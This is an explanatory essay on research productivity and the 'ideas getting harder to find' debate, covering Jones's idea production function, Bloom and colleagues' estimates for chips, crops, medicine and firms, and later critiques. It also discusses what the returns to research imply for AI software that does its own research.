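# Are ideas getting harder to find, and does the pattern hold for AI software?

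## How economists measure the productivity of research

Economists who study long-run growth treat technology as something researchers produce. Their discoveries raise living standards widely because any number of people can use one discovery at the same time. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program, which somebody has to write only once, even though a million workers need a million computers to use it. Ideas are getting harder to find if, over the decades, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage each year instead of by the same percentage.

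*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared research spending with technical progress in computer chips, crops, medicines and American companies. It found that research effort had risen steeply in almost every case, while the pace of progress had not. The same question now matters for AI software, because AI systems do part of the research that improves it, and better software lets the same chips run more of these systems. Whether this feedback loop would speed up or slow down depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. To work that out, AI researchers use an equation that an economist wrote in the 1990s to describe research by human scientists.

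### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model of growth that later brought him a Nobel Prize. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, boils its central assumption down to one line:

growth rate of A = δ × R

Here A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how much each researcher contributes. Economists call this kind of equation an idea production function. It gives the rate of technical progress from the amount of research done and the level of technology already reached. In Romer's version, the level of technology does not appear on the right-hand side. If a hundred researchers improve technology by 2 percent this year, a hundred researchers will still improve it by 2 percent a year a century from now, even though 2 percent of a far more advanced technology is a much bigger step. Past discoveries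 help researchers make these bigger steps, and that help grows exactly fast enough to keep the percentage constant.

The assumption is attractive for policy because it implies that a government can permanently raise the growth rate by permanently raising the number of researchers, say with a subsidy. Awkwardly, it also implies that if the population keeps growing and a steady share of people do research, growth should keep accelerating indefinitely.

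The Stanford economist Charles Jones tested for that acceleration in a 1995 paper. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. On Romer's assumption, productivity growth in both countries should have multiplied as well. Jones plotted total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machinery cannot explain. He found no distinct trend in its growth rate in the United States or Germany, and a downward trend in Japan and France. He wrote that the prediction was "wildly at odds with empirical evidence." Because ideas cross borders, the four countries can also be counted together, but the mismatch remains, since the number of researchers rose in all of them.

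Romer's assumption survived this for a while in a more guarded form. Several economists pointed out in the late 1990s that a bigger economy also makes more kinds of product. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on ten products, and later 10,000 researchers work on a hundred. Each product still has a hundred researchers and improves at the same steady rate, so national totals show ten times the research and no extra growth even though nothing has become harder. Jones replied that this defense works only if the number of products grows in exact proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, growth again accelerates endlessly; if it grows faster, each product gets fewer researchers and its progress fades. His argument concerned how special the assumption is and could not settle whether it is true. Testing that required following one product at a time, which Bloom and colleagues set out to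 do, and this is why so much of the evidence comes from case studies.

### Jones's equation

Alongside the objection, Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a repair: keep Romer's model but loosen the link between past discoveries and present ones. In the notation that Jones uses in more recent work, the repaired idea production function is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the amount by which technology improves per unit of time. On the right, R is research effort, A is the level of technology so far, and δ again sets the scale. The two exponents carry the argument. Dividing both sides by A makes them easier to see:

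growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

β (beta) is the difficulty parameter. It governs how strongly a given amount of research loses its effect on growth as technology advances. With β at zero and λ at one, the equation is Romer's. With β above zero, a fixed team delivers a smaller percentage improvement each year. The usual name for this is fishing out: researchers catch the easy ideas early, and the ones left in the pond cost more to land.

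λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter, and it concerns crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 41 percent faster, because teams chase the same result, spend time coordinating, or take on less able recruits. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the customary label for this, "stepping on toes." Nothing in the mathematics keeps λ below one, and some economists have considered values above it, on the ground that researchers in a larger community learn more from one another. Fishing out depends on how much people have already found, whoever found it and however slowly. Duplication depends on how many are looking right now. A field can suffer badly from one and hardly at all from the other.

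Much of the older literature writes the exponent on A as φ (phi), where φ = 1 − β. A φ below one is therefore equivalent to a β above zero.

All this depends on the definition of an idea, which Bloom and colleagues treat as a proportional improvement, one that raises crop yields or chip density by a given percentage, whatever the starting point. They concede that they chose this definition for convenience and that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Jones (2023) states the finding in those terms in the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*.

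Research productivity can fall when measured by percentage gains and rise when measured by absolute gains. Suppose a machine performs 100 operations a second, and a team adds 10 more in a year, a gain of 10 percent. If β is 0.5, then by the time the machine performs 10,000 operations a second, the same team increases its speed by only 1 percent a year, but that 1 percent is 100 operations a second. The team's work has become ten times harder measured in percentages, but ten times easier measured in operations. The absolute gains shrink only when β exceeds one. With β at 2, the same team would add a tenth of an operation a second per year at that point. So ideas can be getting harder to find even while researchers make larger absolute gains every year, if those gains don't grow exponentially.

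Estimates of research productivity also depend on the units used to measure progress. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note that it may be unclear whether A should be represented by the raw measure of progress, its logarithm or its exponential. They recommend the version for which exponentially growing research would eventually produce exponential growth. Using the square of a machine's speed instead of its speed, for example, would double every growth rate and make research appear twice as productive.

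### Counting research effort

The obvious way to measure research input is to count researchers, but for most industries the available figures are in money. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a laboratory's spending rises from $10 million to $20 million while the cost of a researcher rises from $100,000 to $200,000, its research input stays at 100 researchers. Without this adjustment, research productivity would appear to fall even if it were constant, as in Romer's model, because better technology raises wages and the same team costs more each year. The method also roughly adjusts for declining talent, since a less able recruit who earns less adds less to the total.

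Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. Romer in effect assumed that this ratio stays constant.

Deciding whose effort to count is a harder problem. Erdil and colleagues note that for computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count starts close to zero and grows much faster, so the returns to research look lower. If faster computers or a neighbouring science contributed to the progress, however, dividing that progress by the number of researchers in the field overstates their productivity. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light among their cases but dropped it, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they saw no way to add up the research behind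 them.

### Reading the returns to research off two growth rates

Estimating β and λ separately takes more data than most fields can offer. A certain combination of the two is much easier to get. Suppose a technology has been growing at a steady exponential rate, and research effort has too. The growth rate of A is then constant, so in the equation

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

the right-hand side must be constant as well. That can happen only if R^λ and A^β grow at the same pace. A quantity raised to the power λ grows λ times as fast as the quantity itself, and likewise for β, which means that

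λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β, written r, measures the returns to research. It is the number of times a technology doubles over the long run for each doubling of research effort. Economists can estimate r by dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 as their benchmark, so the β they report for each case is 1/r. A different λ would change β in proportion but would not change r.

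Growth theory that uses this equation with β above zero is called semi-endogenous growth theory. Progress still comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows, and a workforce of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. A subsidy that permanently doubles the number of researchers therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, with technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached (twice as high if r is 1).

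Research productivity can fall while r stays constant. In an invented example, a piece of software doubles in efficiency every year, and so does the number of people who work on it.

| Year | Researchers | Efficiency | Doublings per year | Doublings per year per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |

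Research productivity, in the last column, halves every year. After ten years it has fallen by a factor of about a thousand, a steeper decline than any economists have measured in industry. Yet efficiency and research effort grow at the same rate, so r is exactly 1.

Suppose another technology's researchers double in number every ten years and its performance doubles every forty. Its research productivity halves every ten years, a tenth as fast as in the table. Its r is a quarter, because each doubling of research effort yields only a quarter of a doubling in performance. Its returns are therefore far worse than in the table, even though its research productivity declines more slowly.

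Whenever growth is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, whatever the value of the difficulty parameter β. A steep fall may therefore reflect little more than rapid hiring of researchers. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in computer chips fell quickly because demand for better chips had drawn in researchers at an extraordinary rate, even though β for chips was the smallest positive value among the cases they studied.

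The shortcut assumes steady growth and can mislead when growth is not steady. Suppose the company in the table freezes hiring at 100 people in year 0, with λ and β both equal to one. Efficiency keeps rising, from 1 to about 1.7, then 2.4, then 3.1, but its percentage growth slows each year. Dividing efficiency's growth rate by that of research effort, which is now zero, gives an infinite r, though the true value is still 1. The error is smaller in real cases, but Erdil and colleagues found that for one chess program the ratio was almost three times as high as a fuller statistical estimate. They recommend the shortcut only for rough calculations. With few data points, though, the fuller methods depend heavily on their starting assumptions, and for many technologies a rough calculation is about as much as the data can support.

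### When a technology supplies its own researchers

So far the researchers have come from outside: universities train them and companies hire them. Suppose instead that they are copies of the software they are improving. Let C be the stock of computing power available to run them, and let A be the software's efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Research effort is then

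R = C × A

Hold C fixed and put this into Jones's equation:

growth rate of A = δ × (C × A)^λ ÷ A^β = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises, so progress continues but ever more slowly. If they are equal, growth is steady. The dividing line is therefore r = 1, where r = λ/β.

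The same point can be seen in the table without algebra. That software needed twice as many researchers each year to keep its efficiency doubling annually. If the researchers were copies of the software, each doubling of efficiency would have let the same chips run twice as many of them, exactly the increase required, so efficiency would have kept doubling every year without any hiring. For the slow technology, with an r of a quarter, each doubling of performance takes four doublings of research effort but would supply only one, so progress would slow down if the technology did its own research. With r at 2, each doubling of performance takes half a doubling of effort and would supply a full one, so progress would speed up.

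In all of these examples β is above zero, so ideas get harder to find even in the one that accelerates. The economists' finding therefore does not rule out runaway progress in software, although people who discuss AI sometimes treat it as a refutation. A positive β shows only that growth would fade if the research workforce stayed constant. If the workforce grows with the technology, growth fades only when β is larger than λ. A measured r well below one would be evidence against acceleration from software alone. A long list of fields in which research productivity has fallen does not settle the question until someone compares the fall with the growth that accompanied it.

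Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains one important condition on the threshold, which is that the derivation treats thinking as the only input to research. Improving AI software also takes experiments that need computing power, and more efficient researchers do not necessarily reduce the amount needed. To the extent that experiments hold progress back, r above one is not enough. Holding C fixed errs in the other direction, because the stock of chips keeps growing in practice.

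For the step from A to R to work, A must also measure running efficiency, meaning how little compute the software needs to run. Many published figures instead measure how little compute developers need to train a system, or how few examples it needs to learn from. Epoch AI notes that r = 1 may not be a special threshold for those figures. Ord adds that a feedback loop in running efficiency yields more researchers of the same ability, and would be better described as a labour explosion than an intelligence explosion. Because AI developers could also work on making the researchers cleverer, Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

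Ord and Epoch AI use the letter r for different quantities. Ord's r is the whole exponent on A in the self-supplying equation, 1 + λ − β, while Epoch AI's is λ/β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and Epoch AI's is 2. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ except in special cases such as β = 1.

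## Computer chips, crops, medicines and the American economy

The best-known estimates of β come from Bloom and colleagues, who released a working paper in 2017 and published a revised version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They calculated research effort by dividing research spending by a wage, for which they used the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Progress was harder to measure, and some of their measures of it are much better than others.

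### The American economy since the 1930s

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the growth of total factor productivity, averaged over each decade. They measured research by what the national accounts call investment in intellectual property products, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while productivity growth declined. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5.1 percent a year. The rise in research effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. The 1990s were a partial exception, because growth rose by more than research did. At the average rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13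 years to keep growth steady.

Films and music are odd things to count as research, but including them makes little difference to the result. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, also counted full-time American researchers directly and found a very similar rise. When they added researchers in other rich countries, whose discoveries Americans also use, the decline in research productivity was at least as large.

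A more serious objection, from the late 1990s, is that national totals may only reflect a growing number of products. Jones gives this objection as the reason for writing the paper. If it is right, a given number of corn researchers should have raised yields by the same percentage in 2009 as in 1969, however many other products the economy added in between.

Research might also run into diminishing returns on every existing product while growth continued because people kept inventing new ones, as they did with steam power, electricity, the combustion engine and the semiconductor. This would show up in national figures but not in studies of single products. If new products were the only source of growth, and each researcher increased the number of products at a constant percentage rate, 23 times as many researchers should have made the economy grow 23 times as fast. Bloom and colleagues concede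 that all the additional researchers could have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new ones as productively as ever. But they know of no growth model in which an economy with a rising population would divide its researchers that way.

### Chip density

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a processor chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treated this growth rate, 35 percent a year continuously compounded, as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the semiconductor research of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world. The total rose 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, the doubling time would have shrunk from two years to about six weeks.

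The size of the rise depends on what counts as chip research. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also do other research, so Bloom and colleagues counted only part of each company's research spending, based on the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. When they applied this method to specialist chip makers as well, the estimated rise fell to 8-fold. Other reasonable choices gave estimates as high as 26-fold. An early draft put the rise since 1970 at 25-fold, according to *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

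Counting only Intel's research produces a 347-fold fall in research productivity, mostly because Intel was so small at the start, when it did 0.4 percent of the industry's research. A less extreme form of this error could affect any of these cases. A study that leaves out companies that were important early on and later faded will undercount early research and exaggerate its growth. Bloom and colleagues therefore included firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, which led the industry in 1971 and are no longer household names.

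Transistor counts are also a narrow measure of a chip's value. For the published version, Bloom and colleagues added a broader measure, total factor productivity in semiconductor manufacturing from 1975 to 2011. By this measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13, depending on whose research they included.

### Crop yields

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues smoothed out the effects of weather and compared this growth with public and private research spending on each crop. They measured yield per acre because tractors and satellite navigation also raise output per farmer, while the research they could count was mainly biological and chemical.

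They counted that research in two ways. The narrow count covers only work on the seeds themselves, through cross-breeding and genetic modification. By this count, research effort between 1969 and 2009 rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. Research productivity fell for all four crops, with declines ranging from about 4-fold for cotton to 52-fold for corn. The broad count adds research on pesticides, herbicides and other crop protection. Because that research grew more slowly, the broad count gives smaller declines in productivity of 12-fold for corn, 6-fold for soybeans and 4-fold for wheat.

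For cotton, the broad count reverses the result. Research effort rose only 1.7-fold in forty years, and research productivity rose 1.3 percent a year. This is the only one of the eight crop estimates in which ideas became easier to find, and it relies on some of the weakest data in the study. Bloom and colleagues had no direct figures for how private spending on crop protection was divided among crops, so they averaged three indirect indicators, one of which was pesticide makers' sales. An error in that division could easily turn a small decline into a small rise, but it could hardly produce a 12-fold fall like the one for corn.

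Bloom and colleagues doubt that farmers' move onto poorer land explains the slow growth in yields, because the acreage of some crops shrank and land quality would have had to decline implausibly fast to account for the results. The pattern also appears in data for individual states.

### New drugs and deaths from disease

The simplest measure of progress in medicine is the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. That number showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, while the research effort of pharmaceutical companies rose 9-fold. By 2007, approvals per researcher had fallen to an eleventh of their 1970 level. Several years with more approvals then brought them back to about a fifth of that level.

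The drug result is stronger than those for chips and crops because drug approvals measure an absolute gain, not a percentage. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short notice of the working paper, the commentator asked why proportional growth should be the benchmark. The drug figures don't depend on that choice. Each researcher produced fewer new drugs, and in Jones's equation that can happen only if β is above one or if additional researchers get in one another's way. The second explanation may apply here. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu suggesting that pharmaceutical companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends, which would be a problem of duplication (λ) rather than fishing out.

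A count of approvals gives a cure and a marginal improvement the same weight, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated how many years of life medicine had saved from particular diseases. They multiplied three numbers: the share of deaths caused by a disease, the years of life lost in a typical death from it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. They again used absolute gains, because life expectancy grows along a straight line, rising by about 1.8 years per decade in the United States since 1950. Figures for research spending by disease are hard to find, so they measured research effort by the number of papers about the disease in the medical database PubMed, and separately by the number that reported clinical trials.

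| Disease | Period | Rise in papers | Fall in years saved per paper | Rise in clinical trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24-fold | 25-fold |

For cancer as a whole, the result depends heavily on whether research is measured by papers or clinical trials. Years of life saved per paper hardly fell. Neither count measures research effort well, since scientists may simply publish more than they used to, and trials may have become more common for reasons unrelated to how hard treatments are to find.

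For both cancer categories, research productivity rose substantially from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then began to fall. In 1985 each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. A single value of β cannot describe such a field, and a value estimated from its first decade would be badly wrong for its third.

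### Listed companies

Chips, crops and cancer might be unrepresentative, or the number of companies in each industry might have grown along with research, so that each company's research effort stayed constant. To check, Bloom and colleagues compared the research effort of each publicly traded American company with the growth of its sales, market value, employment and sales per worker. Among the 469 firms whose sales they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at 12 percent of these firms.

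The sample leaves out firms in decades when their sales shrank, which might have distorted the result. When Bloom and colleagues included these firms by treating any growth below 1 percent as 1 percent, the sample doubled and the fall was still 7.9-fold. The larger problem is that sales are a loose measure of ideas. A company's growth tends to slow as it matures, whether or not its researchers are running out of things to discover.

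The published version adds confidential census data on about 1,300 manufacturing firms, including private ones. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity at these firms fell by 7.8 percent a year. It still fell by 6.0 percent a year when they counted scientists directly instead of dividing spending by wages, so the wage adjustment does not create the decline.

### Why chips have the lowest β

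With λ set to one, research productivity in Jones's equation equals δ ÷ A^β, so each 1 percent improvement in a technology lowers research productivity by about β percent. β is therefore the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows. For chips this is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy it is roughly 5 ÷ 1.5, or more than 3. The table gives the main estimates by Bloom and colleagues, with r calculated as 1/β.

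| Case | Annual change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | −5.1% | just over 3 | about 0.3 |
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | about 5 |
| Corn, seeds only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Cotton, seeds only | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
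| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | undefined |
| Wheat, seeds only | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Listed firms, sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, market value | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, employment | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Listed firms, sales per worker | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Medicine is missing because its measures of progress are not exponential growth rates, so β would depend on the units. The negative value for cotton means that, by the broad count, past progress made further progress easier.

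Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet β for chips is about a fifteenth as large, because β measures the fall in productivity relative to the progress made. A comparison with corn shows how much progress chips made. Research on corn seeds rose 23-fold in forty years, and research on chips 18-fold in forty-three. Over roughly those decades, corn yields about doubled, while the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, rose about three-million-fold.

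The values of β also imply how many more researchers a field needs to keep growing at the same rate after a doubling. The chip industry needs about 15 percent more after transistor counts double. The whole economy needs around nine or ten times as many after its productivity doubles, and corn breeding, by the narrow count, would need almost 150 times as many after a doubling. Ideas are getting harder to find in all three cases, but only chips are above r = 1, the point at which a technology that did its own research would start to accelerate.

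Listed firms are too close to that point to tell which side they fall on. If sales grew about 10 percent a year on average, as the table implies, and research effort grew 6.7 percent, the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 1.5, compared with 0.9 in the table. The results differ because the firms' growth was slowing, and the shortcut assumes steady growth.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

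Errors in measuring progress would have to be enormous to overturn the general finding. In most of these cases, research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years. Bloom and colleagues point out that for research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate of each technology would have had to double just as often. Missing one percentage point of growth every year would not change the trend in the growth rate.

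Ideas borrowed from other fields could also distort the estimate for chips, because chip makers use discoveries from materials science that do not appear in their own research budgets. These spillovers could create a false decline in research productivity only if they contributed more in the 1970s than they do now, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence for that. Outside contributions may well have grown faster than the industry's own research, in which case the true β for chips is higher than 0.2 and an r of 5 is too high.

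Undercounting early research would have the opposite effect and make β look too high, but it can't change the conclusion for chips much. The narrowest count of the industry's research gives an r of about 7, and the broadest gives between 4 and 5. Even the Intel figure, which undercounts early research about as badly as possible, gives 2.6. The choice of units matters as much. Transistors shrink in two dimensions, so measuring progress by their width instead of their number halves its rate and gives an r of about 2.5. Measuring it by total factor productivity in chip making gives roughly 3. All of these estimates are well above one, but the figure of 5 is less certain than it looks.

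The wage series may also be slightly off. As more Americans went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the wage of an equally talented researcher rose faster than the data show, and research effort grew more slowly than estimated. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with annual wage growth one percentage point higher, and again with GDP per person in place of wages. Either way, β for the whole economy drops to about 2.5, while β for chips stays at 0.2. Counting foreign research can change β more. For American farming as a whole, β is about 1.5 when they include only American research and almost 3 when they include research worldwide.

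Setting λ to one is the most debatable assumption, because it means researchers never duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that dividing by wages already gives less weight to less talented recruits. They also expect less duplication when a field grows over decades than when it doubles in a single year. As a check, they redid the estimates with λ at 0.75. The annual fall in research productivity shrank from 6.8 to 5.1 percent for chips, and it shrank to 4.1 percent for the economy. Only the estimate for all cancers measured by papers changed sign, from a fall of 0.6 percent a year to a rise of 0.4 percent. Lowering λ hardly affects r, which stays near 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy.

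These checks can't establish why research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues mention two explanations besides fishing out. Established companies may have shifted their research toward defending their market position, and governments may have cut back on the basic research that later inventions draw on. If either happened, β in the table partly reflects how companies and governments chose to spend their money, and researchers with different incentives might find the remaining ideas more easily than these estimates imply.

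## American firms and their patents

Except for new drugs, which they counted individually, Bloom and colleagues mostly measured the output of research by the growth of things like crop yields, transistor counts and company sales. Anything else that slows this growth would therefore look like a shortage of ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or think a new seed too risky. Yields would stagnate even though plant breeders had produced better seeds.

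The strongest challenge to the original finding is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which tried to count ideas directly. It matched US patents to confidential census records of nearly all private American employers outside farming, from 1977 to 2021. The data reproduce the familiar puzzle: growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat while inflation-adjusted research spending roughly tripled. The paper then separated the link between research spending and patents from the link between patents and growth.

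### From research to patents

Patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the mid-2010s. This reverses a trend that had helped start the whole debate, since the falling number of patents per researcher was among the facts that led economists in the 1990s to build models in which ideas get harder to find. Fort and colleagues still see a fall when they look only at publicly traded companies. But those companies hold a shrinking share of American patents, and so do manufacturers, whose share dropped from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s. Studies of either group miss much of the newer research. (The 1.5-fold rise has a gap of its own. It covers only firms that appeared in government surveys of research spending, and those firms hold about 60 percent of the patents.)

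Companies could get more patents per dollar by patenting trivial things, so Fort and colleagues also counted how often other firms' patents cited each patent, and how many patents were "breakthroughs," whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Citations per dollar grew until the last decade of the data and then leveled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, fell back, and ended somewhat above where they began.

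They also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase brought about 4.6 percent more. Firms still ran into diminishing returns when they spent more, but less severely than before.

One result is less favorable to their case. Fort and colleagues used 18 combinations of patent and research measures to estimate how many patents the average firm obtained in each five-year period, after allowing for its research. The number fell clearly in only two. However, one of those two compared patents granted with research spending, which is the most direct comparison available, and it showed patents growing substantially more slowly than the spending predicted.

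### From patents to growth

If patents have not become harder to obtain, the extra research should have raised growth, unless patents have stopped leading to growth. Fort and colleagues found no sign that they had. Around 1980, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster over five years. By 2012–2017, the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth left over after accounting for each firm's patents, size and age rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily.

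They cannot identify the cause from their data. They suspect that ideas now spread less readily between companies, perhaps because large firms have become better at keeping them from rivals. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, also points to slower growth in the labor supply, which has helped lower the rate at which new companies start, and to incumbents that use political connections to hold off competitors. The Asterisk essay puts most of the blame on markets. It cites research showing that productive firms have been losing market share to less productive ones, and that firms behind the leaders in their industry catch up more slowly than they used to.

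The essay also reports that the stock market values the average new patent less than it used to, and cites this as evidence that markets reward good technology less. But investors would also value new patents less if the average patent had become a smaller improvement.

Competition could also offset some of the gains from research. In *The rising returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that research had become much more effective at raising a firm's output. Rivals' research had become more effective too, so each innovation went out of date sooner and contributed less to growth over its life.

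### How large an idea is a patent?

A patent certifies that an invention is new but doesn't measure how much it improves anything. Companies also keep many inventions secret. Fort and colleagues acknowledge these familiar limits of patent data. The more fundamental problem is that they mean something different by research productivity than Bloom and colleagues do.

Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by research spending. Bloom and colleagues divide a percentage growth rate by research effort. In Jones's equation, with the duplication parameter λ at one, the number of new ideas per researcher is

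new ideas ÷ R = δ × A^(1−β)

where A is now the stock of ideas. In Romer's version, with β at zero, patents per researcher should rise in proportion to the stock of patents. With β between zero and one they should still rise, only more slowly than the stock, and with β above one they should fall. A 1.5-fold rise therefore counts against a β above one but is compatible with ideas getting harder to find. If the stock of patents doubled over the period, for example, a 1.5-fold rise would imply a β of about 0.4. (That number would describe patents, and is not comparable with the β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the productivity of the whole economy.) Only if the stock grew by half or less would the rise leave no room for fishing out. It very probably grew by more, since three times the research spending and 1.5 times the patents per dollar imply that annual patenting more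 than quadrupled.

Bloom and colleagues defined an idea as a proportional improvement, and noted that patent statistics fitted this definition for most of the twentieth century. If it still held, four times as many patents a year should have made the economy grow about four times as fast. Growth did not speed up like that, so a defender of the original finding can conclude that the average patent now brings a smaller percentage improvement.

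Fort and colleagues answer that if patents had gotten worse, the link between patents and growth would have weakened, and it did not. But they measure a firm's patenting by the percentage growth in its stock of patents. To grow that stock by 10 percent, a firm with 100 patents needs 10 more, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more. The link can therefore stay strong even if each additional patent contributes less.

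Their own estimates support the same conclusion. They found that patents contributed 4 percentage points to patenting firms' sales growth in 1982–1987 and 2 points in 2012–2017, and between 1 and 4 points in every five-year period. Research spending tripled, yet the growth they attribute to ideas did not rise. They offer other explanations. Breakthroughs come in irregular bursts, for instance, and the data exclude the sales of American companies' foreign factories. Their method also assigns a firm its highest possible rate of patent growth when it first patents, so the rate can only fall afterward. These explanations are reasonable, but they don't rule out the possibility that ideas are being fished out.

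Fort and colleagues' objection that β is too flexible is stronger. Jones's equation can fit any history if you can choose a new β for each industry and period. Economists have also rarely tested whether a growing stock of knowledge causes research productivity to fall, and usually infer this from the fall itself.

### Less able researchers

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) reports that the number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017. Their share of the labor force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, those who joined later were less able on average, and research productivity would have fallen even if ideas had not become harder to find.

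Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average wage, which they expected to correct for some of any fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu point out that the average wage falls along with average ability. If a hundred researchers become half as able and earn half as much, total spending and the average wage both halve, so dividing one by the other still gives a hundred researchers. A proper correction would need the wage of an equally able person in every year, and no statistical agency collects that.

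Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings instead. They used a government survey of college graduates, some of whom were interviewed more than once, that recorded their main activity at work. People who switch between research and other jobs are presumably close to the borderline between the two, so they resemble the people who would become researchers if the research sector expanded. Those who left research had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that borderline researchers are less able than typical ones.

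The switchers could not explain the whole decline, because researchers became a smaller share of college graduates. The number of researchers grew because far more people went to college. To estimate how this affected ability, Ekerdt and Wu looked at earnings, which had become much more unequal since 1960 among both researchers and other graduates, as would be expected if colleges had once admitted mainly the most able and later took in a broader range. They built a model of who goes to college and who then chooses research, fitted it to all these facts, and concluded that the average researcher's ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. A later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data to 2021, also puts the fall at half.

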